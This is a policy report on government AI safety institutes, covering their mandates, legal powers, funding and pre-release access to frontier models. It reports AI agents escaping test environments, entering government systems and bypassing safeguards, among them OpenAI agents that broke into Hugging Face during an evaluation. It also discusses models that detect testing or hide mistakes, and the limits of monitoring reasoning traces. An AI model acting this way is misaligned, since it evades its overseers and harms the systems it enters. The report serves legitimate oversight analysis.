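# Government AI safety institutes: their mandate, their powers and the publication of risk assessments

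## What government AI safety institutes are and where they came from

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests the most capable AI systems, studies how they could cause large-scale harm, and advises on what to do about it. The United Kingdom created the first one in November 2023. The United States announced its own at the same time, and Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and others followed. This report calls all of them institutes, although their official names differ and have changed often. The British and American bodies have both dropped the word "safety" from theirs. Most institutes work with AI companies by agreement and have no power to compel them.

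### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single general-purpose model can write software, explain a virology paper and draft a contract. Which models count as frontier changes quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking skills of closed models, which users can reach only through a company's service, with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An institute that finds a dangerous hacking skill in a closed model may therefore have only about half a year before anyone can download a model with the same skill.

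A developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains frontier models. Firms that build products on those companies' models are not developers in this sense.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. A tester might check whether a model can find a flaw in software, whether it misleads its user without being asked to, or whether it will help with a weapon if the request is disguised. The results can differ, since a model may be able to explain a good deal about toxins but refuse to. The product's safety then depends on how hard the refusal is to get around.

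Refusal training of that kind is a safeguard, a measure built into or around a model to stop harmful use or behaviour. Mitigation is a broader term for anything that lowers the chance or size of a harm, whether inside the model or outside it. For example, a hospital can mitigate harm by patching its computers against AI-assisted hackers.

A risk assessment is a reasoned statement of what could go wrong, how likely it is, how bad it would be and how sure the assessor is. Evaluation results inform it but cannot replace it. A high score on a hacking test, for example, doesn't show who would use the model, whom they would target or what defences they would face. AISI's directors gave the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, a very short risk assessment in November 2026. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that, if development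 continues as it is, AI may gain abilities faster than people get better at supervising and controlling it. In the same sentence, they said that the consequences could be significant and that they themselves were highly uncertain, but they gave no probability. A full assessment would also have to explain how the failure could happen and what might prevent it.

### Why governments wanted their own experts

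The company that builds a new AI model knows the most about what the model can do, but it also has a commercial interest in how it describes the model. A government without technical staff can ask the company about the model, but it cannot check the answers or tell which questions the company has left out.

Peter Kyle (2025), then the UK's science secretary, argued in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, that working with AI companies gives the government the capacity to run scientific tests of new capabilities and their risks. He credited US companies with taking security risks seriously but said that the UK had to scrutinise every model, open or closed, wherever it came from. This broad scrutiny matters in practice because a government that relies on developers' goodwill learns most about the developers that already cooperate.

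Governments also have knowledge that companies lack, including secret facts that partly determine how much a model would help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. Kyle listed the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre among AISI's partners. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute leads unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies on methods and further testing. A university or private testing firm would find it hard to arrange this kind of cooperation.

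In late November 2026, Burnham could compare what AI companies told him with an assessment from government staff. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) recounts that he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November and pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research. He also had a briefing from AISI, which he asked the institute to publish. Its main judgments, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), were that AI that improves itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" and that "no reliable evidence" shows today's safety methods would work well enough on much more powerful AI.

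A government with in-house experts still depends on the industry. AISI advertises its "priority access to top models", but developers grant that access, and its staff include former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Much of its evidence comes through the companies it studies. In-house experts do allow the government to ask precise questions, run its own tests on the answers and notice when something is missing.

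### From a British taskforce to an international network

The UK government set up a temporary team called the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 ("foundation model" is another term for a large general-purpose model) and later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November 2023, the government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the institute as the world's first government-backed AI safety body and the model for those that the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore then set up.

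The American government announced its own AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit and placed it within NIST, according to the wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. As Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) put it, the institute served as "a testing ground of sorts" for new models and worked with companies on evaluation and standards. It had bipartisan support. The British and American institutes soon tested a model together before its release.

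At a second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of that statement and first met in San Francisco in November 2024, hosted by the US Departments of Commerce and State. The British government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. A government can belong without having an institute. Australia was a member from the start but did not announce its institute until a year later. India and China both have bodies of their own but are not members.

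The network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the UK also became its coordinator. The new name fairly describes the members' joint work, which is comparing methods of testing. The members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed a first guide to good practice for outside evaluators, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

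Governments can agree on how to measure AI systems more easily than on what the measurements are for. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) presents American participation as a way to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The US institute's published tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The EU's AI Office, which belongs to the same network, enforces regulation of this kind. The network's members could plausibly agree on how to score a test, but they are unlikely to agree on a common rule for what a company must do when a model fails one.

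### What changed with the names

The word "safety" disappeared from the names of the UK institute, the US institute and the network between February and December 2025. The name changes had different explanations and affected the bodies' work to different degrees.

Kyle renamed the British body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He told Parliament later that month that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had, and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination, which his department handled elsewhere. The OECD's entry, which dates the change a month too early, describes it as broadening the mandate to cover cyber threats and other hostile uses of AI. Kyle's own account suggests a smaller change. He announced one new team, to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse such as fraud and child sexual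 abuse, and closer ties with the security agencies. He also cited a warning from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Risks from the models themselves were an older concern, and AISI's letter of November 2026 is about them, so the institute has not dropped the subject since the renaming.

In the United States the change went further. Axios reported in May 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, but in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CDO Magazine quoted him as explaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" for far too long. The centre stayed within NIST and continued to evaluate models, but its emphasis changed. NIST now describes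 it as industry's main point of contact in the government and tells it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It must also assess the AI systems of America's adversaries. It has since assessed models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and has continued its joint work with AISI.

The American body has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that directs federal agencies to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's page now lists the centre as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Older work on the page still carries the initials CAISI, and this report uses them for the centre under both names because they are more familiar.

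This renaming is a change of vocabulary, and it can mislead. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that developers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. NIST uses "commercial SI systems" for the AI products that companies sell today. Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?*, the day after the signing, that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December, so anyone searching American government documents has to try both terms.

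An institute's place in government can matter more than its name. On 22 July 2026 Burnham's government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in public services moved there too, according to the official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. AISI is now closer to the prime minister, but it still shares a department with officials whose job is to spread the use of AI. GOV.UK's *AI Security Institute* page shows the new arrangement, but on AISI's own website even the page with the November letter to Burnham has a footer that places the institute in the old science department.

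Something similar may be under way in Washington. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House because of trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department. Neither the White House nor the department had commented at the time.

The table lists the main institutes. It shows the parent body in late 2026 for the UK and US institutes. For the other eight, it shows the arrangements when they were founded, some of which may have changed since.

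| Government | Institute | Parent body | Founded | Main function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Cabinet Office | 2023 | Tests frontier models, develops mitigations, advises government |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI, now officially CAISSI) | NIST, Department of Commerce | 2023 | Evaluates models for national security risks, helps write voluntary standards |
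| European Union | European AI Office | European Commission | 2024 | Enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | 2024 | Develops evaluation methods and guidance |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 2024 | Studies and evaluates AI risks |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | 2024 | Researches testing methods and safe deployment |
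| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | 2024 | Funds and carries out research on AI risks |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | 2025 (announced) | Monitors and tests advanced AI, advises government |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | 2025 | Coordinates research at partner institutions |
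| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | None; a coalition of universities and research institutes | 2025 | Represents Chinese AI safety research abroad |

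## Choosing the mandate and the legal powers

A government that sets up an AI safety institute has to decide which risks it covers, where in government it belongs, whether to establish it by statute, what it can compel and how to fund it. The early decisions limit the later ones. An institute that studies biological weapons, for example, needs staff with security clearances and a parent body that can handle classified information. If the institute is to fine companies, the legislature has to pass a law giving it that power.

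### Which risks to cover

The narrowest mandate in use is national security, though it is interpreted fairly broadly. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that AISI deals with serious AI risks that have security implications, from chemical weapons to fraud.

One practical argument for this limit is that an institute's special advantages are classified knowledge and early access to models. Existing regulators can deal with a biased recruitment tool without either, because they can examine it in use.

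In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. It took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier models in defence, where the models' own cyber vulnerabilities are a security risk. The objection identifies a real conflict of interest, because an institute that helps the armed forces adopt a model has a reason to hope that the model passes its tests.

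The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) illustrates a much wider mandate, covering discrimination, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the entire AI supply chain. Such a body would need lawyers, caseworkers and authority over thousands of firms that use AI without developing it. If a government gave this job to an institute of about a hundred scientists, handling complaints would probably take up the time they need for testing.

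A sensible mandate covers risks that can be found only with early or deep access to a frontier model. It would include a model's ability to hack or to help someone develop a pathogen, but mostly leave out unfair credit scoring.

Loss of control belongs in the mandate too, but a security mandate can exclude it because there may be no hostile person to investigate. CAISI's instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" has a similar effect on failures that have yet to happen. Some of these failures have now happened, and *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists AI agents that broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. A legislator who wants an institute to study such failures should name loss of control in the mandate rather than rely on the word "security" to cover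 it.

### Where it sits and what it rests on

AISI is part of a government department and has no legal existence of its own. Ministers renamed it and moved it to another department without an act of Parliament, and they could close it the same way.

Being close to ministers gets the institute heard quickly, as Burnham's briefing in November showed, but it also mixes assessing AI with promoting it. The fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* describes a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government to drive AI strategy and unlock growth. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, a role that included economic growth. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records that Leung gave up both full-time roles for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair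 and the taskforce's security adviser. No public evidence suggests that the overlap has changed a test result, but an outsider reading a reassuring assessment can't easily tell how independent the assessors are of the people promoting the technology.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making AISI an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers. In Britain such a body usually has its own board and budget, and a minister still answers for it in Parliament. Independence makes the institute somewhat slower and takes away some of its informal influence. It also makes the institute harder to redirect when the government changes its mind about AI.

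A statute can protect an institute without giving it any power over companies, and British ministers have at times promised only that protection. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* summarises a commitment to put AISI "on a statutory footing" to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied in a written answer, *AI Security Institute*, that the government believed existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

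### What four institutes can demand

AISI cannot compel developers to do anything. It tests unreleased models when their developers agree, and it can download open-weight models without permission. It can then report its findings to ministers. Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that even when a test reveals a serious risk, AISI can only advise the developer to reduce it.

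CAISI is in much the same legal position. Companies adopt NIST's standards by choice, and the centre tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. Other parts of the American government have powers to compel, but CAISI cannot use them. Bills before Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, though none had become law by early December 2026.

Japan's institute mainly coordinates work between ministries and public research bodies. It also publishes guides to evaluation and to red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). Under a 2025 Japanese law on promoting AI, companies should cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful cases and give guidance. The law sets no penalties, and it gives these functions to the government as a whole rather than to the institute specifically. The institute's influence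 therefore depends on whether ministries and companies use its guides.

The EU AI Office is the exception. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives the European Commission sole power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and Article 88 requires the Commission to entrust that work to the Office. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

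| Articles of the AI Act | What they provide | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| 51 and 52 | Define models with systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will | 2 August 2025 |
| 53 | Companies must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training data | 2 August 2025 |
| 55 | For models with systemic risk, companies must also run evaluations, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | 2 August 2025 |
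| 91 | The Commission may require documents and information | 2 August 2026 |
| 92 | The Commission may evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do it, and may require access, including to source code | 2 August 2026 |
| 93 | The Commission may require a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 2 August 2026 |
| 101 | The Commission may fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |

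Companies that had a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply with the Act. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would postpone the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to dates as late as December 2027 and August 2028. It would not change the dates in the table. It would expand the Office's role to include supervising AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

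The Office may evaluate a model under Article 92 only if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can order a company to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The company has procedural rights throughout and can challenge a fine in court.

The Office also cannot license a model before release. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Office would have a weak legal basis for demanding an unreleased model. AISI and CAISI, which have no powers, regularly test such models by agreement. Article 2 also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Office could not do some of the work that the British and American institutes do with their countries' security agencies.

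| Institute | Type | What it can demand | What it cannot demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Research directorate | Nothing | Access, documents, incident reports, a fix or a delay |
| CAISI | Standards centre | Only what a developer has accepted in an agreement | Access without consent, or compliance with its standards |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Coordinating hub | Nothing from companies | Access, information, or compliance with its guides |
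| EU AI Office | Regulator | Documents, access for evaluation and corrective measures, backed by fines | Approval before release; control over military systems |

### The argument over compulsory powers

The case for compulsion starts with developers' ability to refuse an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation, as some apparently have. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that MPs were worried by press accounts that AISI had been unable to test some models before release, although developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to allow such tests.

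A more serious interruption came in September 2026. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Open-weight models are only months behind, so a delay of that length uses up a noticeable part of the time available for a warning.

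The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments of a risk differ. The lack of guaranteed action is arguably a bigger gap than the lack of guaranteed access, because a developer may willingly hand over its model, hear that a safeguard is weak and release the model anyway.

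ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes closing these gaps by turning AISI into a regulator with authority to enforce safety standards. The September episode supports this less than it seems to, because the developers were responding to their own government. A British legal order would have subjected them to conflicting demands from two governments, and the committee notes that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside the UK's jurisdiction. Britain could threaten to close its market to these firms, as the EU can, but its market is smaller than the EU's.

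On the other side, the Tony Blair Institute argues that becoming a regulator would threaten AISI's status as a trusted technical body. If a developer's engineers notice that a new model sometimes hides its mistakes, but don't yet understand why, they can tell a research partner right away. If that partner could fine their employer, the company's lawyers would want to review the description first, and the engineers might write less down. Formal requests also bring deadlines, rights of reply and appeals. An institute that spends much of its time on these needs more lawyers and may lose researchers who joined to do research.

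Another objection, made by Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, is that Britain depends on foreign models and that regulation delays their arrival. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. These figures only modestly support the argument. Britain has no law on frontier models, so something else must explain its 7%, and the EU's extra four percentage points may be due as much to privacy and competition law as to the AI Act.

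In October 2026 the British government added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, require them to run tests and sanction those that did not comply. The bill could cover a developer because an energy company or data centre relied on its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the aim more mildly, as understanding how AI-related cyber incidents occur and preventing repeats, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow. The bill had not passed by the end of November.

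Unusually, the clause covers frontier models based on the risk that essential services using them, such as hospitals or power stations, might fail. This gives the government a clear public reason to intervene, but a dangerous model that no essential service uses could fall outside the clause.

### Evidence from aviation and nuclear power

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and serious accidents in other forms of transport, then issues non-binding recommendations. It cannot write safety rules, ground an aircraft or fine an airline for unsafe practices. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974, reasoning that an investigator should be independent of the agencies it may have to criticise.

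The Board has strong powers of investigation, so its example does not support creating an institute without powers. Its staff can enter premises, examine records and issue subpoenas. The law bars the use of the Board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, which gives companies less reason to dispute their wording. Manufacturers and airlines take part in the fact-finding because they know the equipment best, and the Board can exclude them if they break its rules.

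The investigation of the door panel that blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024 tested these arrangements. Boeing had strong reasons to want a good relationship with the Board, but goodwill wasn't enough to secure its full cooperation. Two months after the accident, the Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not supplied the names of the workers on the relevant team. Boeing provided names soon after this public complaint. In June the Board cut off the company's access to investigative information because it had shared some with journalists.

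Experience in aviation also suggests that people tell more to someone who cannot punish them. In the mid-1970s the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, wanted pilots to report their own near misses, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power over them, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and removed the names, and the scheme still runs.

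The weakness of the Board's model is that a recommendation can take decades to become a rule. The Board began to call for automatic train control around 1970. Congress required it in 2008, after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in 2020. The model also needs someone who can act on the recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation has to reply to the Board's proposals within 90 days and can then act on them, but AISI has no equivalent recipient because no British regulator is responsible for frontier models. The comparison is also limited because the Board mostly studies accidents after they occur, while an institute aims to find dangerous AI models before they cause harm.

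The US Atomic Energy Commission had all the powers the Board lacks. From 1954 it was responsible both for encouraging a private nuclear power industry and for making it safe. It could license reactors, attach conditions and shut plants down. It also employed excellent scientists and could call on national laboratories, which suggests that a regulator need not be technically weak.

The US Atomic Energy Commission had two conflicting purposes: promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. In the mid-1960s the commission had researchers update an older estimate of what a severe reactor accident could do. The new figures were worse, and the commission did not publish the study until 1973. At public hearings on emergency cooling systems in the early 1970s, some of its own experts revealed doubts that the commission had played down. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. A new Nuclear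 Regulatory Commission took over safety, and another agency took over research and promotion. The new regulator got its own research office so that it would not have to rely entirely on research by the agency promoting nuclear power.

The separation helped, but the staff who moved to the new regulator brought their attitudes with them. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the regulator.

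The nuclear case has more to do with where an institute sits in government than with whether it should have powers. CAISI belongs to the department that promotes American business. The EU AI Office has a unit for AI safety and others that encourage innovation. AISI has colleagues with similar roles in the Cabinet Office. The Atomic Energy Commission had a whole industry to build, and none of these bodies does, but each has colleagues who would prefer its findings to be favourable.

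The cases suggest that the two sides are partly arguing about different powers. Those who fear that developers will refuse access mostly need an institute that can obtain a model and the facts about it, while those who fear a loss of candour object mainly to fines and orders. A legislature could give an institute a right to information and access, prevent what engineers tell it from being used to impose penalties, and require a minister or regulator to answer its recommendations in public by a deadline. Another body would decide on fines and recalls. This arrangement would not resolve a clash with a foreign government, and developers' lawyers would still read the statute closely, but it would make refusal unlawful and put any decision to overrule the institute's advice on record.

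### Money, staff and pay

AISI is the best-funded institute of its type. The Budget of 28 October 2026 gave it more, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets out the sums:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £120 million, additional | Testing new AI systems, research, technical standards |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million, including £100 million for a new laboratory | Detecting biological threats, developing medical countermeasures |
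| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding cyber vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Cyber defence with AI agents |

The Treasury announced AISI's £120 million as a total, not an annual budget. A month later the Prime Minister's Office cited £500 million from the Budget, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. These larger sums also cover cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. If the £120 million is part of the £500 million, AISI gets a little under a quarter of that money.

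OpenAI and Anthropic will give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their AI models, twice the laboratory's public funding. The laboratory is separate from AISI and has a different job, so the gift does not compromise AISI's tests. An institute that accepted this much support from companies it assesses would find it harder to defend its independence. It is safer for the legislature to fund the institute, ideally for several years at a time, so that neither a developer nor an annoyed minister can quickly cut off the money.

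Most of the money goes on staff. *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament by the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026), puts AISI's technical staff at more than 100. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with drawing strong technical talent into government even though it pays less than the private sector. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, made up of an ordinary civil service salary and a large allowance for technical skills. That is generous by civil service standards, but frontier developers pay experienced researchers several times as much. AISI can instead offer early access to models from competing companies and a direct route to ministers. If developers withdrew access, the institute would lose evidence and probably some of its staff.

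The other institutes have had fewer resources. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, and the ordinary federal pay scale is capped just below $200,000. Japan's institute started with a few dozen people. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy officials, and they handled the whole AI Act as well as the promotion of AI. Many of its technical specialists are on fixed-term contracts with pay set by EU grade. The Office would therefore struggle to examine much of the material it could demand.

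Legal powers and technical staff have to grow together, and the staff take longer to build up. In a speech published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Britain's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

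The first sign that an institute has too few people is usually work left undone. It tests the models that are easiest to obtain and skips the rest. It reuses old automated tests because nobody has time to write harder ones, and it starts to quote developers' own results instead of checking them, as it once did. It reports its findings after the model is on sale. A parliamentary committee can watch for this by asking each year for the share of major releases tested, the number of days between access and a finding, and the number of vacant technical posts.

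A mandate that is too broad causes many of the same problems in a body that looks well funded, because each new task takes specialists away from testing. AISI took on several new tasks in autumn 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), it is working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Prime Minister's Office promised that it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and offered its expertise to other countries and developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to help build a British industry of private AI testers, which they acknowledge is beyond its current remit.

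They also warn against overstretching the technical staff, and cite funding other people's research as an example of work to avoid. The AI Security Institute already advertises more than £15 million in research grants. Grants can be a cheap way to get work done that the institute has no time for, but someone with technical judgement has to choose the projects and read the results. A minister who adds a task should say which existing one the institute may drop, or how many more specialists it can hire.

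## Getting access to models before release

What AISI or CAISI can learn from testing an unreleased model depends on the terms the developer agrees to. Pre-deployment access can mean a login for a few days, or months of working in the developer's office with the right to question its engineers.

### What a tester needs

Testers need time because computers can speed up only part of the work. Suppose a hacking exercise takes a model ten hours and the testers want to run it twenty times. Running the attempts in parallel cuts the total from more than eight days to ten hours, but a person still has to read the transcripts, notice that the model got stuck on a broken tool, repair the test and start again. The developer needs time as well, because a weakness that the institute reports just before launch will probably remain in the released product.

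Testers need many queries to find rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of a thousand, a tester has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once in a hundred runs, and needs around 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. A developer can therefore prevent such a search by holding the tester to an ordinary customer's usage limits, even if it refuses no requests.

When a model refuses a dangerous request, testers don't find out what it could have done. They therefore ask for a second version with the safeguards reduced or removed, so they can measure what the model could do if someone later found a way around the refusals. They still need the ordinary version to see how hard the safeguards are to get around.

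Most frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary. The full text may show that a model suspected it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour weaker evidence of how it will behave after release. The text is not a complete record of how the model reached its answer, so innocent-looking reasoning doesn't prove much.

The developer's own test results help a tester decide what to examine, and the private version can differ from the public one. In a public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speed-up factor just below two, and readers of the public version could not have known it was so close. Anthropic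 thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private report and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

Reviewers also need answers that only a document's authors can give. METR had more than two dozen questions when it reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, on the danger from AI that automates research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic answered them and supplied five passages missing from the public version, along with a draft of its internal review.

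Access to models that only the developer's staff use is the hardest to obtain. Companies use new models for coding and experiments well before customers see them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive or undermine the people overseeing them. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model. A tester who receives only the model can't check these procedures.

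Developers have shown that they can share internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

### CAISI's agreements

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 and had renegotiated its agreements with them to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that these two older partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Such memoranda usually record the parties' intentions and contain little that either side can enforce.

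NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let CAISI evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do research with the developers. Developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which should let officials check a model's answers against secret information without sharing that information with the company.

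By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models. The figure combines tests done before and after release, so outsiders can't tell how often CAISI tested a model early enough to affect its launch. NIST's announcement also omits how long CAISI gets with each model and whether developers have to provide raw reasoning or internal models, so it reveals very little about what access the agreements guarantee.

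The White House has been more secretive about its own plans for vetting models before release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House did not intend to publish its framework for this voluntary process and would share the details only with companies that might take part. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some officials believed an executive order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did. CAISI expected to keep evaluating models, but it was unclear whether it would be able to publish its findings.

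### AISI's access and the interruption of September 2026

Less is public about AISI's terms. The British government published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these are broad statements of cooperation that do not promise AISI a minimum period of access to each model. Until September 2026, the leading developers let AISI test most of their models before release.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences with relaxed safeguards, and offered it only to approved American organisations. AISI did not get it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of the decision and describes it as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*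 (Jones, 2026) notes that AISI did test OpenAI's Astra that week. OpenAI classes Astra's cybersecurity capability as "critical".

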